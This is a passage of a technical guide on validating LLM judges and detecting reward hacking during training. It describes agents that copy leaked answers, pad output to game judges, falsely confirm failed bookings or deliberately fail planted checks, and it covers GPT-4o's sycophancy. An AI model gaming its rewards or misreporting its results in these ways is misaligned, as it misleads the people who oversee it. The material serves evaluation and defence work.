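Here $Q$ is the average reference score, calculated separately for the answers the judge picks, for randomly picked answers, and for the best available answers. The judge recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain over random picking. It picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random pick.

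The overall correlation was higher because prompts differ in difficulty. All four answers to a hard prompt tend to be poor, and both the judge and the reference give them low scores. A judge that only recognized hard prompts would therefore agree with the reference quite well, but it could not choose between two answers. To separate the two abilities, split each score into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average. The overall correlation is then

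$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_J W_R}$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge ($J$) and the reference ($R$). In Landesberg's data, 26 percent of the judge's variance and 19 percent of the reference's lay within prompts. The second term is therefore $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose an answer.

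The choice of drafts also affects the result. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Ana should rank drafts that are close in quality, since a run will mostly compare such drafts. With ten drafts she can spot a useless judge, but she can't measure recovery precisely. Even with reference scores for about 500 prompts, Landesberg's 95 percent confidence interval for recovery ran from 17 to 29 percent.

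#### Comparing instead of scoring

Some of the lost gain was due to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In a further test of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge directly which answer was better. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery for best-of-2 rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. On pairs that tied in the separate scores but not in the direct comparison, the judge's choice was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

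Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison also did worse in a small best-of-4 test in which the judge compared all six pairs. Recovery was 12.3 percent instead of 26.2 percent with GPT-4.1-mini, and 68.6 percent instead of 79.8 percent with GPT-5. Ana should test the format she plans to use with the number of drafts she plans to compare.

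#### Agreement by chance

If the judge only passes or fails outputs, simple agreement with people can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are acceptable and the judge passes all 100. It agrees with Ana 90 percent of the time without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Both are 0.9 here, so kappa is zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that on the benchmark MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Google recommends chance-corrected measures in its audit guidance, as Lagonsin reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (October 2026).

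### Scoring the same text again

Ana next has the judge score 20 drafts five times each and measures how much each draft's scores vary. These 100 calls require no human grading and are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 8 percent. If the noise is as large as the differences between drafts, a run will largely select drafts that got lucky scores. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance is to treat large swings in score as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.

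Ana should repeat some of the scoring on another day. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that the results of an identical test changed by as much as 10 to 15 percent from one day to the next. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and uses AI judges to check their output. The pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model. If Ana keeps her 20 drafts and their scores, she can rescore the same drafts later to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the work.

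Rescoring can't reveal a consistent error, such as two extra points for every padded draft.

### Scoring outputs that deserve low marks

To find consistent errors, Ana gives the judge some bad outputs:

- **An empty document.** A normal score points to a fault in the software around the judge, like the one that entered a 3 for everything in Wahi's loop.
- **A generic report** that would fit any city. A high score means the judge rewards the topic more than the content.
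- **A good draft with two pages of padding.** It should score no higher than the original.
- **A good draft with its main finding reversed.** It should score much lower.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, define two measures for tests of this kind. A language model makes a worse version of each of $N$ outputs, and another version that differs only in wording or order. With scores scaled from 0 to 1,

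$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{I}[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i] \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |s_i - s_i^{\text{same}}|$$

Ana needs both, because a judge that gives every text 0.5 has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. She should also look at the size of each change, since even a tiny drop counts as a success when measuring sensitivity. If reversing the main finding lowers the score by 3 points but padding raises it by 5, optimization will favor a long, wrong report over a short, correct one. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made tool for researchers who don't want to build such tests themselves.

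Subtle errors are the hardest for judges to catch. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes tests in which 14 models accepted more than 96 percent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of wrong ones. If 95 percent of the outputs in a test are correct, a judge with those rates can be right about 92 percent of the time. In a software example from Wahi, the judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would have crashed under sustained load. A human expert gave the program 1.

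Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old as a violation when it checked one rule, but found no violation when it checked the whole list containing that rule. Ana should therefore test each fault with the full rubric as well as with the single criterion it violates.

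These checks miss any fault that Ana doesn't think of.

#### Agents that only appear to succeed

An agent can politely confirm a booking that has failed, and a judge that reads only the record of the agent's work may accept the confirmation. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such errors by having a program revise a judge's rubric using examples of attempts known to have succeeded or failed. They tested this method on simulated customer-service tasks, for which a program could check the final state of the database.

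The false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, was 17.3 percent with a generic rubric and 11.5 percent with the revised one. The paper describes the second rate as roughly half the first, but it is only a third lower, a difference of three attempts. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly between the two rubrics.

This is weak evidence for the new rubric, but Quinn and colleagues make a good case for measuring false passes separately. A false pass can put a broken agent into use, which is worse than the retry that a wrong rejection leads to. False passes are even more harmful in hill-climbing, because the optimizer keeps them and builds on them.

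#### Having the judge answer first

Another way to reduce false passes is to have the judge solve the task before it sees the candidate answer, and accept the candidate only if the two answers match. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) calls this commit-first judging. Gozel cites earlier work in which judges accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when they reasoned with the candidate in view, but only 1.2 percent when they committed to their own answer first. Yet none of the 24 relevant default setups in eight widely used evaluation toolkits worked this way.

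Gozel tested the method on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in 12 rounds of eight, and the two best programs of each round became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge, while hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

One task was to merge time intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs with an ordinary judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

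On a second task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging raised the number of high-scoring but faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own answer was wrong.

Gozel therefore recommends checking beforehand whether the judge can do the task. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. The check cost 15 pence for Opus and 3 for Haiku.

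The check is sensible, but the evidence that it predicts the outcome is limited. Opus failed the interval task in two of its three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked in both runs, presumably because Opus happened to commit to a correct answer each time. The evidence also covers only four tasks, two of which were so easy that no faulty programs could win.

An open-ended task has no single answer that the judge could give in advance, but parts of the task may have one. Before showing the judge Ana's report, she could give the judge one of the cited studies and ask what the study found.

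### Best-of-n with human grades

In the fourth check, the judge chooses the texts instead of Ana. She generates 64 drafts for each of many requests and has the judge score them all. She then picks the highest-scoring draft among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and adds the first draft as a baseline. People grade these drafts without knowing their scores or how many other drafts each one beat.

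The results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the judge and the people both use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Drafts compared | Judge's score for the winner | Human grade for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The judge's score is already too high with four drafts, but ordinary noise would produce such a gap even while quality kept rising. The drop in human grades from 5.8 to 5.3 is more serious, because it means the judge's picks from 64 drafts are worse than its picks from 16. Ana could still use this judge for best-of-16, but she shouldn't train a model on its scores.

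The number of human grades she needs depends on what she wants to detect. Suppose she compares two winners for each request, and the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

requests. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, detecting the drop of 0.5 takes 126 requests. That would be 252 grades, but in a quarter of cases the same draft wins among 16 and among 64, so about 220 are enough. At ten minutes each, they take about 37 hours.

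The gap between score and quality is much easier to detect than the decline in quality. From one draft to 64, the judge's score rises by 2.5 points, while the human grade rises by only 0.3, from 5.0 to 5.3. If the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, Ana can detect it with about a dozen requests and two dozen grades. She can therefore learn in an afternoon that the score exaggerates progress, but she needs about a week to learn that quality is falling. Grading only the first drafts and the winners among 64 would save time but miss the decline, because the winners still get higher grades than the first drafts.

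Landesberg ran a small version of this check on 24 prompts, with four answers to each from the same model and a stronger AI judge in place of human graders. The overall correlation was 0.70, but picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt recovered only 2.2 percent of the possible gain. The exact figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but the result shows that selection can work very badly despite a high correlation.

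### Planting cases with a known result

Ana can also plant a case that no agent can pass honestly. If an agent passes it, she knows that answers have leaked, even if she doesn't know how. Wahi's tests included such a case by accident, and it exposed the agents that were copying answers. Its expected answer treated a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Across six sets of tests, the copying agents always scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every set of tests and auditing any perfect score.

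In open-ended work, Ana could ask for the main findings of a council survey that never took place. An honest writer would report finding no such survey. If the judge gives credit for the findings, either the writer invented them or the judge credited findings that weren't in the report.

A planted case won't catch an agent that raises its score without access to the answers, such as the one that opened every explanation with terms that the judge scored highly. An agent that recognizes the case can also fail it on purpose.

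#### Outputs that must fail

Rohlfs and colleagues used planted cases for the opposite purpose, because MagicSchool's judges were flagging far too many outputs as faulty. A second AI judge re-examined 140,000 flagged outputs and did not confirm the fault in 94 percent of them. The team made the rubrics more lenient and chose a suitable judge model for each of 21 kinds of fault. For most kinds, they also ran the judge several times and flagged an output only if it failed every run.

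These changes could have made the judges too lenient, so the team also wrote 570 outputs with unmistakable faults. The final judges caught all of them. On a separate set of 2,482 test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while justified flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were justified rose from 0.6 to 48.9 percent.

The improvement may be smaller on new cases because the team had adjusted the judges on those same 2,482. They also reviewed the earlier flags partly with fixed rules, but the later ones entirely by hand. Some faults had only 12 planted outputs, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent. Subtle faults may be even harder to catch.

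MagicSchool designed its rule to save its analysts' time, but the rule would be risky as a target for optimization. If a single run fails a faulty output 80 percent of the time, five independent runs will all fail it only 33 percent of the time, so the output passes in about two cases out of three. AICET recommends almost the opposite, treating an output as suspect if even a few judges object. This produces more false alarms but far fewer false passes.

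### Outputs that only optimization will produce

The main weakness of all these checks is that a judge may pass them on today's outputs and still fail on the ones that optimization will produce. No test before a run can rule this out. The best-of-n check comes closest to the conditions of a run, but 126 requests with 64 drafts each give only about 8,000 drafts. If a trick that fools the judge occurs in one draft out of 100,000, Ana's sample has only an 8 percent chance of containing it. In a training run with 1.2 million outputs, like those of Liu and colleagues, the trick would turn up about 12 times even if training did nothing to encourage it.

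Ana can improve her chances by deliberately looking for such tricks. She could show a model the judge's scores and ask it to write useless reports that score as high as possible. She could also do a short trial run and have people grade the results. Gozel's experiment was much like a trial run, and all its runs and controls cost about 27 pounds in total. If the judge fails, Ana has to repair it. If it passes, she has evidence only that it works under about as much optimization pressure as she applied, so she still has to monitor the real run.

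The checks also become less reliable with reuse. If Ana revises her judge until it handles the same 20 drafts correctly, it may handle only those drafts well, as happened with Wahi's 15 repositories. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes a similar problem with public benchmarks and proves that a developer who maximizes the score on a published, fixed set of tasks may neglect anything important that the tasks leave out.

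Keeping the tasks private and drawing some at random for each round helps, because a developer who doesn't know what will come up has to prepare broadly. But each round reveals some of the tasks. If there are $F$ relevant tasks and each round reveals $k$ of them, the loss from specialization after $t$ rounds is, under the paper's assumptions, at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + F}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each round's score noisier.

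Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the developer still learns what kinds of tasks to expect. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator has to keep adding tasks that cover what the test has neglected, for instance after users complain. In their simulation with 400 tasks, the loss peaked and then declined when the evaluator made these corrections; otherwise it kept growing.

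Ana can do the same on a small scale. She can hold back some of her test drafts while she adjusts the judge. After each run, she can add outputs on which the judge and the human graders disagreed, since these show which faults the old drafts didn't cover.

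## Detecting divergence during a run

Even an updated set of test drafts comes from past runs, so Ana also has to check the current run as it happens. She can't detect divergence from the training judge's score, so she needs a second measurement that is practical to repeat and a rule for when to stop the run.

### Two judges on the same answers

Ana sets aside a few hundred held-out requests. The current policy answers them at regular intervals, and both the training judge and a stronger reference judge score the answers. Ana plots the two average scores to see whether they diverge. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it was affordable for a check every 20 steps but not for every training output.

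The distance between the two curves means little, since one judge may simply be stricter. Let $Q(t)$ be the average true quality at step $t$, and suppose that each judge adds a constant bias, $b_P$ for the training judge and $b_R$ for the reference judge:

$$P(t) = Q(t) + b_P \qquad R(t) = Q(t) + b_R$$

Between any two steps, the biases cancel:

$$P(t_2) - P(t_1) = Q(t_2) - Q(t_1) = R(t_2) - R(t_1)$$

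The two curves therefore rise and fall together. If one rises while the other falls, at least one judge's errors must have changed as the policy changed.

Usually these are the training judge's errors, because the policy is learning to exploit them, but they can also be the reference judge's. Suppose true quality rises from 5 to 5.5 while the share of reports with tables grows from 10 to 90 percent. If the reference judge takes off a point for tables, its average drops by 0.3 and Ana gets a false alarm. A reference judge that adds a point for tables is more dangerous. If quality falls from 5 to 4.5 with the same growth in tables, its average still rises by 0.3 and Ana gets no alarm.

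### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) used this method on Qwen3 models trained with rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The medical models answered 1,000 questions from the HealthBench-Hard benchmark at every check, and the science models answered 368 from the ResearchQA benchmark. None of these questions appeared in training.

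For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The science model's reference score fell much more, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

A change in the reference judge's errors probably can't explain this. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not on 41.5 percent of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5 percent.

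A strict reference judge could produce such a gap but could not have changed the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

#### Removing criteria at random

The researchers also tried to slow the decline. A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every step. Once the policy finds a cheap way to count as "well organized", such as opening with a bulleted summary, it can collect those points on every question. Rubric dropout removes a random share $f$ of the criteria at each training step, but always keeps at least three:

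$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept. All answers to the same prompt are scored with the same criteria removed, because GRPO compares them with one another. The regular checks use the full rubric.

Suppose two answers lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion worth 10 and the other because of ten criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being removed, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the lead from one criterion and 1.6 for the lead from ten. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than broad improvement does. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

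The table gives the reference scores of the 8-billion-parameter models, in percent.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, with little effect on the training reward. It did not stop the decline, and even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Removing 60 percent of the criteria, tested only in medicine, was slightly worse than removing none.

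The gains from dropout are more convincing in science than in medicine. The researchers trained almost every model only once, but they repeated one medical setting, a 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria removed. Its late scores were 26.2 percent in one run and 23.1 percent in the other, compared with 23.2 percent without dropout. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as any gain in medicine.

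Many rubrics also state the same requirement several times. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. If they are removed as a block, the requirement disappears half the time. Block removal beat independent removal in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain becomes a loss if one compares the earlier pair of runs.

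Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science model lost 17 points between its peak and the late stage of training, and dropout recovered only 7 of them. The peak is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements. Still, a researcher who had saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) at step 200 would have had a much better model than any at the end of training.

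### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the peak without a second judge. At each check, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

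$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ the number of answers to each, and $\ell$ the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). If $\ell$ is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

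Answers written with the rubric are a useful target because they are good from the start. In the medical run with the weak training judge, the reference panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's answers without the rubric never scored much above 0.38. When the policy learns tricks that only the weak judge rewards, its answers without the rubric stop getting closer to those written with it.

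Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score always peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so it provided no signal to stop earlier. In medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training judge's peak.

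The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise and then level off correlate strongly. With the strong judge, all the curves peaked near the end, so only the runs with the weak judge tested whether the gap predicts an earlier peak. These runs lasted about 475 steps, so an error of 100 steps is fairly large.

The gap also can't show problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on most prompts. In a run like that, Ana would see the gap improve while her reports got worse.

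### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for reward hacking in a training log. It can read the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics from every step, but it isn't told about the bonus CHERRL adds for a chosen feature. The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and counts how often it occurs at different steps. It then looks more closely at the steps around any increase. In one medical run, it found the closing phrase "feel free" this way.

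The table compares its estimates with those of Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Claude Opus, and those of a fixed monitor that reads three outputs from each of 16 steps and judges every step separately.

| Run | Onset of hacking (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
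| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | none |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | none |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | none |

The log-reading agent placed the onset within the range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. It cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code. Its descriptions were less reliable than its estimates of the onset. In the tone run, for example, it reported "meta-commentary padding" instead of kind wishes.

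How quickly the agent would raise an alarm during training is unknown. Wang and colleagues gave it the complete logs of finished runs, so it could use later outputs to confirm that a change had lasted. An agent monitoring a run in progress would have to wait for those outputs.

Its false-alarm rate is unknown too, because all six logs contained hacking. An agent that always reported hacking would have detected every case, although it could not have dated the onset so well. Wang and colleagues had two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, but left them out of this test.

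Ana can do the same search by hand. If many recent high-scoring reports share an odd feature, she counts how often it appears in outputs from five or six widely spaced checkpoints, then reads more closely where it becomes common. This method would have made OpenAI's goblins easy to find once someone thought to count them.

### Rolling correlation

*Better Call Reward*, the study of a model trained on legal questions, tracked whether outputs with higher proxy scores were also more often correct. At each point $t$ in the log, it calculated the correlation between the two scores over a window of the latest $W$ outputs:

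$$\rho_t = \text{corr}\left(\{r_{\text{proxy}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\ \{r_{\text{true}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\right)$$

The true score was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. With a window of 128 outputs, the correlation ended at −0.020. This is indistinguishable from zero, because chance alone moves a correlation over that many outputs by about 0.09.

The correlation between the proxy reward and the true score stayed near zero for most of the run, which showed that the proxy was poor but not when the damage began. The correlation can also fall in a successful run, because the true score varies little once nearly all answers are correct. The averages of the two scores are easier to interpret. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true score averaged 0.03, barely better than giving no answer.

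Ana has no such true score for her reports. She could instead use a reference judge's scores for a sample of the training outputs, but that judge's errors would affect the result.

The study also tried a "Confidence Theater Score", meant to measure how much an answer merely looked like the work of a lawyer. The score depended almost entirely on length, which training also rewarded. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

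Simple counts would have been more useful. The average answer grew from 136 tokens to about 250, just under the limit of 256, and the share of answers that ended with the required yes or no fell from 90 to 11 percent. The science model in *Rubric Dropout* also reached its length limit. Ana should plot the share of outputs that reach the limit in every run, since this is free and doesn't require a judge.

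### The GPT-4o rollback

People who read outputs can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where some readers noticed such faults, but the company gave more weight to its metrics.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

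Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no pre-release evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway, completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

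The favorable user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. The test was therefore close to evaluating a policy with the same judge used to train it.

OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell from this case how reliable such doubts are, or how many good releases a rule based on them alone would delay. But a vague doubt takes little work to investigate. Someone could have given the old and new models fifty messages containing a bad idea and counted how often each model praised it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good.

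Ana can use her readers more systematically by giving them reports from an early, a middle and a recent checkpoint. The reports all answer the same requests and are shown in random order, without scores or step numbers. For each request, the readers choose the best report and write down anything that bothers them. If she is running agents instead of training a model, she can add check-ins like Arcadia's.

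### A stopping rule

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a training job after a fixed number of consecutive declines in a separate evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. The tests used simulated training curves based on the pattern Gao and colleagues found, so they don't show how well the rule works with a real reference judge.

Ana can adapt the rule to allow for noise. She sets aside 200 requests, saves a checkpoint every 40 steps and has both judges score each checkpoint's reports on those requests from 0 to 10. She expects the difference between two checkpoints' reference scores on the same request to have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average difference over 200 requests then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.14. She decides before the run to stop when the reference score has been at least 0.3 below its best value for three checks in a row while the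 training judge's score is higher than it was at the checkpoint with the best reference score.

The run might go like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Training judge | Reference judge | Below best | Checks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – | 0 |
| 40 | 5.9 | 5.5 | – | 0 |
| 80 | 6.6 | 5.9 | – | 0 |
| 120 | 7.1 | 6.2 | – | 0 |
| 160 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 6.3 | – | 0 |
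| 240 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 280 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 320 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 3 |

Ana stops the run at step 320 and goes back to the checkpoint from step 200. The delay wastes 120 steps of computing but does not harm the final model. A rule that required three consecutive declines would have reset the count after the small recovery at step 280.

She waits for three checks because the best score so far is partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, an eleventh that is just as good has about a 10 percent chance of scoring 0.3 or more below the best. The chance that three such checkpoints in a row all score that low is about 1 percent.

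The rule needs a few additions. If both scores fall together, the cause is probably something other than overoptimization, such as a bug in the training software. If the reference score levels off without falling, Ana should limit how long she pays for training that brings no measurable benefit. If her readers find a serious fault, she should pause the run whatever the scores are.

The score of 6.3 at step 200 is probably slightly too high, because she chose that checkpoint for its score. She therefore scores it again on new requests and has people compare it with the untrained model. With 19 requests, she has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 1.3 points if the difference between two reports on the same request has a standard deviation of 2. This takes 38 grades, or a little over six hours at ten minutes each.

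### Reference judges that share errors

A reference judge may make the same mistakes as the training judge, in which case both curves rise while quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their own panel.

Their data suggest that judges on a panel share some mistakes. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria, but scored only about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human experts. If judges were right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, any two would agree only 68 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different answers and different measures, and the experts were probably inconsistent too. Still, adding another model to a panel may provide less independent evidence than expected.

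Ana can reduce the overlap by choosing a reference that differs from the training judge in more than the model. *Rubric Dropout* used a judge from another company, new questions and different rubrics. But both sets of rubrics could omit a fault that rubric writers tend to overlook. A judge that compares whole reports without a rubric catches some of these faults, and human grades for a small sample reveal more.

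### Detectors that become targets

Once Ana uses a reference score to make decisions, she is also selecting for its errors. Choosing one checkpoint from a single run selects for them only mildly, because the policy has never received the reference score as a reward. But if she tries twenty training setups and keeps the one with the highest reference score, she may pick a setup whose style the reference judge overrates. Testing the setup on new requests won't correct that error, because the same judge will overrate the style again.

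Training on the detector creates much more pressure. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), realistic monitors led to worse models than idealized monitors of similar accuracy. The self-internalization gap would be a poor reward for a similar reason. A policy could close the gap by learning to ignore the rubric in its prompt, which would make its answers with the rubric worse instead of making its answers without the rubric better.

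Ana should therefore keep the detectors out of the reward and record how many decisions she has based on each one. She should also keep one set of requests and a few human graders out of these decisions, and use them only once, to evaluate the model she intends to keep.
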